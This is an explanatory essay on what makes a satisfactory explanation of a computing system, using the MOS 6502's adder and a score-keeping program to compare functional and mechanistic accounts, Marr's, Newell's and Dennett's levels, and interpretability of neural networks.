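# What Counts as a Satisfactory Explanation of How a Computing System Works

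## A microprocessor described from transistors to programs

To explain how a computing system works is to show how its operations combine to produce what it does. Philosophers of science, neuroscientists and artificial intelligence researchers have all asked when such an explanation is good enough, and they face the same difficulty because two different kinds of account pass for explanations. One lists a system's parts and the connections between them, while the other describes what the parts do and how they together produce the behaviour of the whole. An engineer can have a complete and correct parts list without knowing what the system computes.

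The difference is clearest in a machine that is fully understood, such as the MOS 6502. It is a microprocessor, a single chip that carries out a program's instructions one after another. MOS Technology, a small firm in Pennsylvania, launched it in September 1975 at $25, and it later ran the Apple II, the Commodore PET and many other home computers. The Atari video game console used a nearly identical chip, the 6507. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on the 6502 because engineers already understand it from the single transistor up to the running program.

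### From a switch to an adder

The smallest parts that matter here are transistors. In *The 6502 microprocessor chip* (2013), Ken Shirriff counts 4,528 of them, of which 3,510 act as switches and 1,018 as resistors. A switch is a gap between two conducting regions of silicon, with a control wire running over the gap on a thin layer of insulation. Current can cross the gap only when the control wire has a positive voltage. Each resistor, called a pull-up, connects a wire to the 5-volt supply, which keeps the wire at a high voltage unless a switch connects it to ground. Only two ranges of voltage matter, high and low. For the chip's interrupt pin, MOS Technology's *MCS6500 Microcomputer Family Hardware Manual* (1976) specifies voltages above 2.4 volts as high and below 0.4 volts as low. Engineers write high as 1 and low as 0, and call each digit a bit.

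Three transistors make a logic gate, a circuit whose output bit depends on its input bits by a fixed rule. In a NAND gate ("not and"), two switches are connected one behind the other between a pulled-up wire and ground, so the wire drops to 0 only when both inputs are 1. In a NOR gate ("not or"), the switches are side by side, so either input alone can pull the wire down to 0. The 6502 relies heavily on these two gates because, as Shirriff explains, AND and OR are harder to build from transistors of this type. Gates can be combined to produce other rules. For example, XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when its two inputs differ, which happens exactly when their NAND is 1 and their NOR is 0.

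A few more gates make a one-bit adder, also called a full adder. Shirriff defines it in a later piece on another chip, *Reverse-engineering the 8086's Arithmetic/Logic Unit from die photos* (2020): it adds two bits and a carry-in, and puts out a sum bit and a carry-out. If the two bits are *a* and *b* and the carry-in is *c*, then

sum = *a* XOR *b* XOR *c*

carry = *ab* OR *c*(*a* XOR *b*)

where letters written side by side stand for AND. The sum is 1 when an odd number of the three inputs are 1. The carry is 1 when at least two of them are, either because *a* and *b* are both 1 or because just one of them is and a carry has come in. Eight such adders in a row, each handing its carry to its neighbour on the left, add two bytes. A byte is eight bits, enough for the whole numbers from 0 to 255.

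Take 45 + 27. In binary, where the columns are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on from the right, 45 is 00101101 and 27 is 00011011. The addition runs from the rightmost column to the leftmost:

| Column worth | Bit of 45 (*a*) | Bit of 27 (*b*) | Carry in (*c*) | Sum | Carry out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
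| 16 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 32 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 64 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 128 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reading the sum bits from the bottom of the table up gives 01001000, which is 64 + 8, or 72.

The two formulas hold for all eight adders, but the adders' circuits on the silicon are not all the same. *Integrated circuit microprocessor with parallel binary adder having on-the-fly correction*, a patent from the same years, describes an eight-bit microprocessor adder in which the even-numbered columns share one circuit and the odd-numbered columns another. Balazs Beregnyei's *6502 Integration*, which describes the chip's circuits block by block, likewise reports that the carry travels through the 6502's eight bits "with alternate logic". The designs probably alternate because a NAND or NOR gate inverts its result, and alternating them avoids having to invert every carry back.

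The adders belong to the arithmetic logic unit, or ALU, which does all the chip's arithmetic and logic. According to Beregnyei, the ALU computes all its functions at once, whatever the instruction, and control wires then select one result. So while the chip adds 45 and 27, it also computes their AND (9), OR (63) and XOR (54), but doesn't use those results. One gate can contribute to several functions, so there can be several correct answers to what it is for. The NAND gate in each column contributes to the sum, and the chip also uses it to shift a byte one place to the right. In the leftmost column, the NAND gate also feeds the circuit that Shirriff traces, which signals when the sum of two signed numbers is out of range.

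### From the adder to a game

The ALU cannot hold a result for longer than one tick of the chip's clock, so the chip stores values in registers, most of which hold one byte each. The accumulator supplies one of the two numbers in an addition and receives the result. The program counter, which is two bytes long, holds the memory address of the next piece of the program. A status register holds flags, which are single bits that record such things as whether the last addition carried a 1 out of its leftmost column.

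All the processor does is repeat one cycle. It sends out the address in the program counter, and memory returns a byte containing an instruction's code. A decoder uses this code and a count of clock ticks to set the control wires. The decoder is a regular grid of NOR gates that fills about the top fifth of the chip. The control wires open and close the paths between the registers, ALU and memory, and data moves along the open paths. The cycle then repeats with the next instruction. The engineers at MOS Technology called a computer built this way "very simple in its detail and very complex in its overall operation".

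Programmers work with the instruction set, which is the chip's 56 operations (55 at its launch). Jonas and Kording illustrate the cycle with an instruction that adds the contents of register A to those of register B. This is a simplification, since the 6502 has no register B. Its add instruction, ADC, adds a byte from memory and the carry flag to the accumulator and stores the result there. The company's *MCS6500 Microcomputer Family Programming Manual* gives this as A + M + C → A. The carry flag lets a program add numbers too large for one byte. The program adds the low bytes first, then adds the high bytes along with any carry.

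Now imagine a game that keeps its score as a plain binary number. The player has 45 points and catches something worth 27. Four instructions bring the score up to date:

```
LDA score    copy the score (45) into the accumulator
CLC          set the carry flag to 0
ADC bonus    add the bonus (27) and the carry flag
STA score    copy the result (72) back to memory
```

When both numbers are in the first 256 bytes of memory, where short addresses suffice, the four instructions occupy seven bytes and take eleven clock cycles, or eleven microseconds at the chip's basic speed of one million cycles a second. An appendix to the *Hardware Manual* lists what happens in each cycle and shows that the instructions overlap. ADC takes three cycles, in which the processor fetches the instruction code, the address of the bonus and the bonus itself. The processor then does the addition while it is already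 fetching STA. A programmer can ignore this overlap because the program behaves as if each instruction finished before the next began.

The game's programmer chose to store the score in plain binary. The chip also has a decimal mode, in which each half of a byte stands for one decimal digit, so 45, 27 and 72 would be 01000101, 00100111 and 01110010. Nothing in a byte shows which convention applies, or whether the number is signed. The Programming Manual points out that the adder can handle negative numbers without alteration, "by merely changing the way the results are interpreted".

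### One event in four vocabularies

There are at least four ways to report the addition, which is a single event. An electrician could report that the voltages on eight pins of the chip are low, low, low, high, high, low, high, high, and three microseconds later are low, high, low, low, high, low, low, low. Someone who knows logic circuits would say that a row of one-bit adders received 00101101 and 00011011 and produced 01001000, with a carry out of each of the six rightmost columns. A programmer would say that ADC added 27 to an accumulator holding 45. The player would say that the score went from 45 to 72.

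Each of these vocabularies belongs to a level of description, a set of terms in which one can describe the whole system. The word "score" doesn't appear in a list of transistors, and the player can describe the game without mentioning a carry. At any level, people may want a structural or a functional description. A structural description gives a system's components, their properties and their connections. The most thorough one for the 6502 is its netlist, the complete list of the chip's components and the wires joining them. A functional account describes what a system or a part does and how its operations combine to do it, such as "Eight adders, each passing its carry to the next, sum two bytes." A diagram of which gate connects to which is a structural description above the transistor level, and a single transistor can have a functional account, such as "This pull-up keeps the wire high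 until a switch grounds it."

How much of all this an explanation needs depends on its explanandum, the fact or capacity it is supposed to explain. If the score comes out as 73 instead of 72, the first thing to check is whether the programmer left out CLC. The 6502 always includes the carry flag when it adds, as 8bitworkshop's *ADC (ADd with Carry)* notes, so a 1 left over from an earlier sum goes into the total. In that case every transistor has worked correctly, and a search among them would find no fault. If the score comes out as 56, it is 16 too low, which is what happens when the carry out of the fourth column from the right never reaches the fifth. The four instructions are correct, so somebody will have to look at the gates. Both explananda concern a wrong score in the same game on the same chip, but explaining the first requires looking at the program and explaining the second requires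 looking at the circuit.

Neural networks, the trained systems behind present-day artificial intelligence, raise the same questions, with less documentation to help answer them. A neural network is a large calculation arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to each total. The results, called activations, go on to the next layer. In the simplest design, one activation is *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*), where the *x*'s are the incoming numbers, the *w*'s are weights, *b* is another stored number and *f* is the fixed function. The weights are set by a training procedure rather than a programmer. The procedure adjusts them slightly, over many examples, until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones. Developers can read every weight and record every activation, much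 as a simulator of the 6502 gives the voltage on every wire, but they have no program listing and no manual for the parts. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a trained network gets from its inputs to its outputs.

Programmers knew the 6502's instruction set from the start and wrote thousands of programs with it, but the public had no netlist, or list of the chip's transistors and their connections, until decades later. James, Silverman and Silverman (2010) produced one in *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action*. They photographed the chip's surface, stripped it down to the silicon and photographed it again. They then traced each layer as a set of polygons and worked out the wires and transistors from where the polygons overlap. They made eight errors among more than 20,000 components and caught them all along the way. A simulator built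 on this netlist runs the old games, and Jonas and Kording estimate that it generates roughly 1.5 gigabytes of state information a second.

A reader given only the netlist, the simulator and its recordings would have an accurate record of every voltage involved in changing 45 to 72, but could study all of it without learning that the chip adds, let alone that it is keeping score. The four-line program omits almost all of this detail and is no more accurate, yet someone who reads it knows how the score went up. Both descriptions are true and the recordings are much more complete, so the program must be a better explanation for some reason other than truth or completeness.

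## Describing parts and explaining functions

Getting from the netlist to the program requires deciding which of a part's effects are worth mentioning. A transistor in the adder switches current on and off, but it also gives off heat and takes up room on the silicon. Any engineer would say that its function is to switch current and that the heat is an unwanted side effect. Philosophers have two main ways of explaining why that is right, and these do not always assign the same function to a part.

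### Two senses of "function"

In one sense, a part's function is its causal role, meaning what it contributes to something the whole system can do. *Functional Analysis* (Cummins 1975) gives the standard version. If an adequate explanation of how a system does something relies on a part's capacity to do a simpler thing, then doing that simpler thing is the part's function relative to that explanation. For example, biologists rely on the heart's capacity to pump when they explain how the circulatory system carries oxygen, so pumping is the heart's function in that explanation. The heart also thumps, but thumping is not its function there because it doesn't help explain how oxygen is carried.

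The transistor passes this test easily. An explanation of how the adder gets from 45 and 27 to 72 relies on the transistor's switching and leaves out its heat. But a part's function depends on what is being explained. If an engineer wants to explain how the chip warms the inside of a computer's case, the transistor's heat belongs in the explanation, and giving off heat seems to become its function. Cummins discusses a similar case, the "circulatory noise" that a mammal's heart and vessels make together. He answers that talk of functions is more or less apt, with no sharp line. It is most apt when the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the one they explain, differ from it in type, and need a complex organisation to produce it. Addition meets all three conditions, since no single switch can add and most arrangements of switches can't either. The chip's warmth is only the combined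 warmth of its parts, so calling heating a function of the transistor is strained, though not exactly false.

In the other sense, a part's function is what its designers put it there to do or, in a living thing, what natural selection favoured it for doing. Producing heat is not a transistor's function in this sense, whatever is being explained, because the engineers at MOS Technology wanted switches and put up with the heat. A part can also have a design function that it cannot perform. If a speck of dust ruins a transistor during manufacture, its design function is still to switch, but it doesn't have that function in the causal-role sense, which requires that the part can actually perform it.

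Cummins sets designers' intentions aside because brains and organisms have no designer, and because a complex computer's real functions may differ from its intended ones. The two differed in the 6502, whose designers assigned meanings to 151 of the 256 possible instruction codes. The other codes set the control wires in combinations that nobody had planned, and one of them loads the same byte into two registers at once. Programmers discovered this code and used it, so the double load has a causal role in their programs but no design function.

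*Functional Analysis* treats a part's history as irrelevant to its function. Many freshwater protozoa have a small organ that pumps out excess water. Some marine protozoa have the same organ but no excess water, so Cummins infers that the organ did not arise because of what it does. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* (1993) accepts that functional analysis mainly aims to explain what a system can do now, but objects that Cummins misrepresents how evolutionary explanations use functions. It suggests that a constraint based on a part's history would solve some problems with functional explanation. For explaining how a system works, defining function by causal role is still more useful than defining it by history. It is also easier to apply to a neural network, since no designer chose the weights. But it depends on having an adequate explanation of the whole system's capacity.

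### Taking a capacity apart

Cummins describes two ways to explain a capacity. One is to bring it under a general law, as Archimedes' principle explains why any object that weighs less than the water it displaces will rise. The other, functional analysis, breaks a capacity into simpler capacities that amount to the original one when exercised in an organised way. Cummins calls this organisation a "program", meaning anything that a flow chart could show. On an assembly line, for example, each worker can do one small task, and the order of the tasks explains how the line can produce a car.

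The 6502's capacity to add two bytes breaks down into eight one-bit additions and passing carries between them. One-bit addition breaks down into the capacities of gates, which break down into a transistor's capacity to switch. The analysis ends there, because physical law explains why a positive voltage on the control wire lets current cross the gap.

The simpler capacities need not belong to separate parts. The 6502 has no instruction for multiplying, so programs multiply by shifting and adding repeatedly. This explains how the chip multiplies, but the whole chip performs the shifts and additions one after another, using the same adders each time. Weiskopf points out in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* that an analysis of this kind may leave entirely open how a system divides into parts.

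An account of a mechanism, by contrast, has to mention parts. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to a finishing one. One of their examples is how a nerve cell loses its negative charge. Positive charge spreading along the cell repels a positively charged helix in a protein that spans the cell's membrane. The helix turns and opens a pore. Other parts of the protein bend into the pore, and their charges allow only sodium ions through. The ions flow in and make the inside less negative. Each step produces the next because of the shapes, positions and charges of the parts.

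Machamer and colleagues observe that each field ends its descriptions at parts it regards as unproblematic, which in molecular neurobiology are molecules and ions. They also distinguish two kinds of incomplete description, schemas and sketches. A schema is an abstract description that scientists could fill in with parts and activities they already know, while a sketch has gaps that nobody can fill yet. The biochemist Paul Zamecnik's 1953 diagram of how cells make proteins showed where the energy came from and where the work took place, but it included nothing that could put the amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in the right order. A year later James Watson proposed that amino acids drop into differently shaped holes in RNA. His proposal filled the gap and made the process intelligible, but it was wrong. Machamer and colleagues conclude that an explanation can make a phenomenon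 intelligible without being correct, which is a good reason not to judge explanations by the sense of understanding they give.

### Is a functional analysis an unfinished mechanism?

"Eight adders, each passing its carry to the next, sum two bytes" gives no materials, positions or voltages. In 2011 the philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver, the latter a co-author of *Thinking about Mechanisms*, argued that descriptions of this kind are mechanism sketches. Their subject was psychology, which often explains memory or face recognition without mentioning neurons. The short notice *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches* announced their conclusion that functional analyses are "just elliptical mechanistic explanations". The argument has five steps:

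1. A functional analysis explains a capacity by simpler capacities.
2. The simpler capacities explain it only if they are a real part of how the system works. Otherwise they are an arbitrary way of dividing up its behaviour.
3. If they are real, then particular components, or particular configurations of components, must exercise them.
4. So a functional analysis that explains anything describes a mechanism, and leaves out some or all of the structure.
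5. A description of a mechanism with such gaps is a sketch, which is an incomplete mechanistic explanation.

Since psychologists explain capacities by functional analysis, it would follow that psychological explanations are incomplete mechanistic ones.

*Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* is sympathetic to this conclusion but criticizes the argument for it. Piccinini and Craver's premise is about what functional analyses are, but they support it with claims about what a good functional analysis should do. Psychologists may well have reason to want the boxes in their diagrams to match parts of the brain, but it does not follow that their explanations already refer to such parts. The paper suggests looking for historical evidence instead, such as psychologists replacing functional terms with the names of neural structures over time.

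The conclusion also combines several claims, three of which Barberis (2013) separates in *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*. "No distinctness" is the claim that functional analyses and mechanistic explanations are the same kind of explanation. "Integration" adds that this kind is mechanistic. "Subordination" is the claim that a functional analysis is unsatisfactory because it omits structure. Barberis accepts the first in a weak form, since both use idealised models, and argues that the other two cannot both be true.

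Barberis starts from a trade-off between precision and generality. Adding detail to a description narrows the range of possible systems it fits, so nobody can maximise both. His example is lateral inhibition, in which active light receptors in an eye reduce the activity of others. It occurs in the simple compound eye of the horseshoe crab and in the far more complex eyes of vertebrates, and it explains why illusory stripes appear at the edge of a brightness gradient. A precise model of the crab's eye would miss what the two kinds of eye have in common. Barberis then argues that if mechanists value generality, a functional analysis that gives up detail to gain generality can be a satisfactory explanation, and subordination is false. If they don't, functional analysis follows different standards from mechanistic explanation, and integration is false.

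A mechanist can answer by giving up subordination. As Barberis notes, Craver had already granted in 2009 that abstract diagrams of the hippocampus, a brain region, reveal regularities that detailed drawings hide. On this view, a description that leaves out details scientists could supply is a schema, and only gaps in their knowledge make it a sketch. The mechanist can keep integration, but it no longer implies that psychologists should be dissatisfied with their explanations.

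Weiskopf attacks integration more directly, citing models that seem to explain even though some of their components match no part of the brain. One model of sentence comprehension has a single limited resource, "activation", which stands for many things in the brain, including neurotransmitters, metabolism and the connections between regions. A model of object recognition has seven layers, which may not each have a separate region of the visual cortex. It also uses infinitely fast links to make distant units fire together, which its makers knew to be physically impossible. Weiskopf rejects the charge that these models are sketches awaiting more detail, because further detail would often also be functional and would bring them no closer to a list of parts. Researchers can still use the models to work out what would happen under different conditions, and experiments can confirm or refute them.

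The infinitely fast links are the weakest of these examples. Weiskopf himself says that something in the brain does their job and that its workings are poorly understood, which is very close to the definition of a sketch. "Activation" is harder for a mechanist to deal with. Stuart Glennan, who regards such models as mechanistic, allows a part to be complex and widely distributed. Weiskopf objects that if a part can be spread across the brain, it is no longer clear what calling something a mechanism rules out. The third step of Piccinini and Craver's argument has the same weakness, because "configurations of components" can cover almost anything.

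Mechanists also worry that without knowledge of the parts, nobody can distinguish how a system actually works from how it might work. But behaviour alone is sometimes enough to distinguish them. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, discusses an experiment by Saul Sternberg that another critic, Lawrence Shapiro, had used against Piccinini and Craver. Sternberg showed people a list of numbers and, after a delay, a test number. They pulled one lever if the number had been on the list and another if it had not. If they had searched their memory and stopped at a match, "yes" answers would have been faster on average than "no" answers. The times were equal, so Sternberg inferred that people check the whole list before answering, an explanation that doesn't refer to neurons.

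Rumana concedes this case and narrows the mechanists' claim. She argues that the claim fails for explanations of general types of behaviour and for questions of the form "why this rather than that?" She defends it only for a full explanation of a single event, including everything that made any difference to it. On the 6502, a missing CLC instruction explains why the score is 73 rather than 72, but a full explanation of that one addition would have to include the transistors.

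Rumana then raises her own objection, which applies even to the narrower claim. Psychologists want to explain how people get answers right, and what makes an answer right may lie outside the mechanism. In Sternberg's experiment, ink marks form digits, the digits stand for numbers, the test number is or is not on the list, and the instructions make one lever correct. None of this is a cause inside the participant's head. If tasks exist independently of the mechanisms that perform them, then a functional analysis refers to something that no description of the mechanism contains. Rumana does not settle whether tasks do exist independently. Her opponents can reply that a task is just what a mechanism does, or what natural selection favoured it for doing. They can also deny that a match between task and mechanism is the kind of dependence that explanations describe.

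The chip provides some support for her objection. The byte 01001000 stands for 72 in plain binary and 48 in the decimal convention, but the eight voltages are the same in both cases. The engineers provided for both conventions and left the choice to the programmer, so a mechanist who appeals to design function would have trouble using the engineers' intentions to settle which reading is correct.

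### Two ways to carry

Comparing two fully understood adders makes it easier to judge how much the missing structure matters. The 6502's adder passes its carry along column by column, a design called ripple carry. A carry-lookahead adder computes each column's carry directly from the original inputs. Eight-bit versions of the two give the same answer for all 131,072 combinations of two bytes and a carry-in, so "it adds" is true of both. Philosophers call it multiple realisation when different structures carry out the same function.

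The difference is a matter of simple algebra. Let *g* = *ab*, which is 1 when a column generates a carry by itself, and let *p* = *a* XOR *b*, which is 1 when the column passes on a carry that it receives. The formula for the carry then becomes *g* OR *pc*. Number the columns from 0 on the right, and let *c*₀ be the carry into the whole adder. The ripple adder computes

*c*₁ = *g*₀ OR *p*₀*c*₀

*c*₂ = *g*₁ OR *p*₁*c*₁

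*c*₃ = *g*₂ OR *p*₂*c*₂

and so on, and each line has to wait for the one above it. Substituting each line into the next removes the waiting:

*c*₃ = *g*₂ OR *p*₂*g*₁ OR *p*₂*p*₁*g*₀ OR *p*₂*p*₁*p*₀*c*₀

The lookahead adder has a circuit for each of these longer formulas. For 45 + 27, *c*₃ is 1 because column 0 generates a carry and columns 1 and 2 pass it on, which makes the term *p*₂*p*₁*g*₀ equal to 1.

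The description "it adds" doesn't specify how long an addition takes. If every gate takes one step and can have as many inputs as it needs, the *g*'s and *p*'s are ready after one step, and each carry formula takes two more. The ripple adder then needs 17 steps to produce its last carry, and the lookahead adder needs three. But the carry formulas require 36 AND gates in the lookahead adder and only eight in the ripple adder. In chips built like the 6502, a gate draws current whenever its output is low, so the faster adder will usually use more power.

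The two adders also fail differently. Suppose the wire bringing the carry into the 16s column breaks and always reads 0. In the ripple adder, the later columns lose their carries too, and 45 + 27 comes out as 56. In the lookahead adder, the later columns get their carries without using that wire, so only one bit is wrong and the answer is 88. An engineer who knew only that the chip adds could not predict either number, but could tell the two designs apart by cutting the wire.

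The mechanists are right that "it adds" leaves out something needed to answer these questions, but much of what is missing is functional. The formulas for *c*₃ describe how operations combine, and they would also hold for an adder made of relays or water valves. In the vision scientist David Marr's terms, the two adders compute the same function by different algorithms. Only some of the answers, such as how many nanoseconds a step takes or how much current a gate draws, depend on the physical parts. Filling in a functional analysis can therefore mean, as Weiskopf says, adding more functional analysis before describing any physical parts.

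The two adders also show a limit of multiple realisation. Rumana cites the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's example of jade, a name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. They look alike and are similarly tough, but Kim argues that we cannot safely extend findings about one to the other, because they are different materials with different causal powers. The same is true of adders when the question is about faults. An engineer who has learned from ripple adders that this broken wire makes the sum 16 too low will be wrong about the lookahead adder, where it makes the sum 16 too high. Findings about sums do carry over, because anything that adds bytes correctly will turn 45 and 27 into 72.

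The choice of adder doesn't affect the answers to several other questions. With either one, 200 + 100 gives 44 and a carry, because a byte can't hold 300. A missing CLC can turn a score of 72 into 73, and replacing one adder with the other wouldn't remove the extra point.

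## Marr's three levels and other ways to divide a system into levels

Some questions about the chip depend on the choice of adder and others only on the program, so anyone explaining the chip has to decide which terms to use. The best-known guide to that decision comes from David Marr, who developed it after becoming dissatisfied with his own 1969 theory of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. The theory treated the cerebellum as a simple memory for motor skills. Marr (1982) recalls in *The Philosophy and the Approach* that even if the theory was correct, it did not help anyone program a mechanical arm. He thought that finding a brain cell that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother would be no more helpful, because nobody would know why the cell existed or how to build one.

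### Three questions about a cash register

Marr concluded that a full understanding of any machine that processes information has to answer three sets of questions:

1. Computational theory. What is the machine trying to compute, why is that the right thing to compute, and by what logic does its strategy work?
2. Representation and algorithm. How can a machine put this theory into practice? In particular, how does it represent the input and output, and what algorithm turns one into the other?
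3. Hardware implementation. "How can the representation and algorithm be realized physically?"

Marr's example is a supermarket cash register. It computes addition, which takes a pair of numbers to a single number. He uses four facts about shopping to explain why it adds rather than multiplies. First, buying nothing costs nothing, and adding nothing to a purchase leaves its price unchanged. Second, the order in which goods reach the cashier doesn't affect the total. Third, sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each separately doesn't affect it either. Fourth, buying something and returning it for a refund costs nothing overall. Marr says it is a theorem that these conditions define addition, so addition is the right thing for the machine to compute.

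The four rules don't quite single out addition. Bitwise XOR also satisfies them all, if entering a price a second time counts as a refund. A cash register that used XOR would charge 54 cents for items priced at 45 and 27 cents, and nothing for two items at the same price. Marr needs a further rule, such as that adding a one-cent item to any purchase raises the bill by one cent. By the rule about piles, adding a 27-cent item must then raise the bill by as much as adding 27 one-cent items one at a time, which is 27 cents. Only addition satisfies all five rules.

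The "why" matters because an input-output rule alone can't show that an answer is wrong. On the 6502, adding 200 and 100 gives 44, with a carry. A table of the adder's inputs and outputs would list this result alongside 45 plus 27 giving 72, and the adder is working properly in both cases. Eight-bit addition without the carry obeys all four of Marr's rules and breaks only the fifth, since adding 1 to 255 gives 0. But if a player's score falls from 200 to 44 after they catch something worth 100, the score is wrong, because points, like prices, are supposed to add up. The programmer therefore has to keep the carry and store large scores in two bytes.

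Marr's second level covers the choice between binary and decimal, and between ripple carry and lookahead. He defines a representation as a formal system that makes certain information explicit, usually while making other information harder to recover. Binary makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of 2, and decimal makes it easy to see whether it is a power of 10. The third level covers the transistors. The same algorithm can run on different hardware. A child adding on paper may use the same algorithm as the cash register, and two engineers built a computer out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that ran a standard algorithm for never losing at tic-tac-toe.

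The levels constrain one another only loosely, so Marr expected that some phenomena could be explained at just one or two of them. The eye's physical mechanisms mainly explain the afterimage that people see after looking at a light bulb. An explanation of the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations, has to mention the two equally plausible solid shapes it could depict. Marr still considered the top level the most important. He compared trying to understand perception by studying only neurons to trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers, without aerodynamics. The comparison applies to someone trying to make sense of the four-line program, but an engineer investigating why the score is 56 already knows that the points should be added and still has to find the fault.

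*Marr's Three Levels* (McClamrock, 1991) calls the threefold distinction "promising but nonetheless misleading", and one reason to agree can be seen in the 6502. The designer of an adder treats ADC as the computation to be carried out and ripple carry as an algorithm for it. A programmer treats ADC as a single step in an algorithm and ripple carry as part of the hardware. Marr's three questions are useful to both, so they don't divide the chip into exactly three layers.

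### Newell and Dennett on the same wrong scores

Computer engineers already had a longer list of levels. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980) describes it as running from devices through circuits and logic to programs. Each level has its own medium, such as voltages for circuits, bits for logic and symbols for programs, which is why Newell also calls the program level the symbol level. Engineers can define a level in its own terms or in terms of the level below, and the two definitions have to agree. The 6502's programming manual defines the instruction set in its own terms, and the netlist implies the lower-level definition. The two agree on the documented instruction codes, but only the netlist covers the undocumented ones.

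Newell proposed another level above the program, the knowledge level. At this level, the system is an agent with goals, possible actions and knowledge, and it obeys one law: if it knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Newell admitted that this level suffers from "radical incompleteness". In Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, a princess knows which of two doors hides a tiger and which hides a beautiful rival, and she signals to her lover which one to open. Her goals conflict, so a complete list of what she knows and wants would not be enough to predict her choice.

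Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, had described something very similar as a way of playing against a chess computer. An opponent who takes what he calls the intentional stance assumes that the computer has certain goals and information and will make the most rational move. Someone who takes the design stance predicts its behaviour by assuming that each part of the design, whether a subroutine or a transistor, does its job. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts its behaviour from the machine's actual physical state and the laws of nature. Dennett regards the choice of stance as pragmatic and "not intrinsically right or wrong". An opponent will take the intentional stance, a redesigner the design stance and a repairman the physical stance. Newell, by contrast, held that computer levels reflect the nature of the physical world and are not merely points of view.

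We can use the missing CLC and the broken carry wire to compare these approaches. The table gives their predictions for 45 + 27, and the last row gives the actual score.

| Basis for the prediction | No fault | CLC missing | Wire broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goals and knowledge (knowledge level, intentional stance) | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Program and manual (symbol level, design stance) | 72 | 73 | 72 |
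| Program and gate diagram (logic level, design stance) | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| Physical state of the chip (device level, physical stance) | 72 | 73 | 56 |
| Actual score | 72 | 73 | 56 |

The errors follow the pattern Dennett describes. Design-stance predictions fail when something breaks, and intentional-stance predictions also fail when the design is poor. Marr's computational theory would also give 72 in every column, but that is not a failure of the theory, because it specifies what the score should be, and 73 and 56 are wrong because they differ from it.

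Dennett also claims that only the physical stance can predict a malfunction, which is too strong. Somebody has to examine the silicon to find the broken wire, but can then work out from the gate diagram alone that the score will be 56. Newell's account fits this better. He says errors at one level spread upwards and produce behaviour the higher level can't explain, and engineers deal with them by making side studies of the level below. Few people take a purely physical stance towards a computer. Even the simulator built from the 6502's netlist models each transistor as a switch or a pull-up, and so relies on the parts working as designed.

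### Parts and descriptions

Newell's levels involve two different relations. A step up can combine parts into a whole, as when eight bits make up an eight-bit string. It can also describe the same thing in less detail, since a bit is a single voltage described only as high or low.

Craver argues in *Levels* (2015) that people confuse such relations because they use the word "level" for all of them. He recommends asking what kinds of things are being sorted into levels, what puts two of them at different levels, and what puts two at the same level. In his "levels of mechanisms", a component is at a lower level than the mechanism whose behaviour it contributes to. Craver distinguishes these levels from Marr's, which are not related as parts and wholes.

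The NAND gate in the 16s column is part of the adder. It has a location, it is smaller than the adder, and if an engineer cut it out, the rest of the adder would remain and would get some sums wrong. "Adds" is not part of the adder or of anything else. It describes what the whole adder does, and nobody could remove the adding and leave the gates working as before. Both the gate and the adder have more and less detailed descriptions:

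| | One gate | The whole adder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less detail | Gives 0 only when both inputs are 1 | Adds two bytes and a carry |
| More detail | Output voltage falls when both switches conduct | Voltage on every wire, moment by moment |

Moving across the table changes which object is being described, while moving down it changes only how much the description includes. One gate can cause another to switch, but the adding is all of that switching, described briefly. Someone who confuses the two directions may look for a place on the chip where the adding happens in addition to the switching, or suppose that the adding causes the switching.

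Part-whole levels are also local. The NAND gate is at a lower level than the adder. But the NAND gate and a NOR gate in the instruction decoder are not at different levels, because neither is part of the other, and Craver's account defines no further relation between their levels. In this sense the chip has no single layer containing all its gates, although it does have a logic level in Newell's sense. *Levels of Organization* goes further and argues that even levels of mechanisms are a flawed idea, which scientists could replace with the clearer notions of scale and composition. This would change little in a description of the 6502, since "the gate is part of the adder" is already a statement about composition.

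### Is one level the right one?

Researchers disagree about what the parts of a neural network are. Neurons, the units that each produce one activation, are the obvious candidates, but a single neuron often has no clear role. Many researchers look instead for features, which are patterns of activation, often spread over many neurons, that stand for something such as the Golden Gate Bridge. One tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a long list of patterns and rebuilds each set of activations from a few of them. The researcher chooses the length of the list. A longer list may split one broad feature into several narrow ones, and nobody has a principled way to decide which list is correct.

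Lee Sharkey and colleagues, in a 2025 review of the field's open problems, described the ambition as "carving neural networks at their joints". In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) object that this phrase assumes a network has one natural set of parts, regardless of what a researcher wants to explain. They point out that feature splitting is a problem only if one makes this assumption. In biology, mechanisms sit inside other mechanisms. A neuron's firing is a simple step in one mechanism, and that step is itself explained by ion channels opening and closing. Neither level is more real or more mechanistic than the other. Williams and colleagues conclude that researchers may need different decompositions to control a network's outputs, understand how it generalises and detect deception, and that they should judge each decomposition by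 how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

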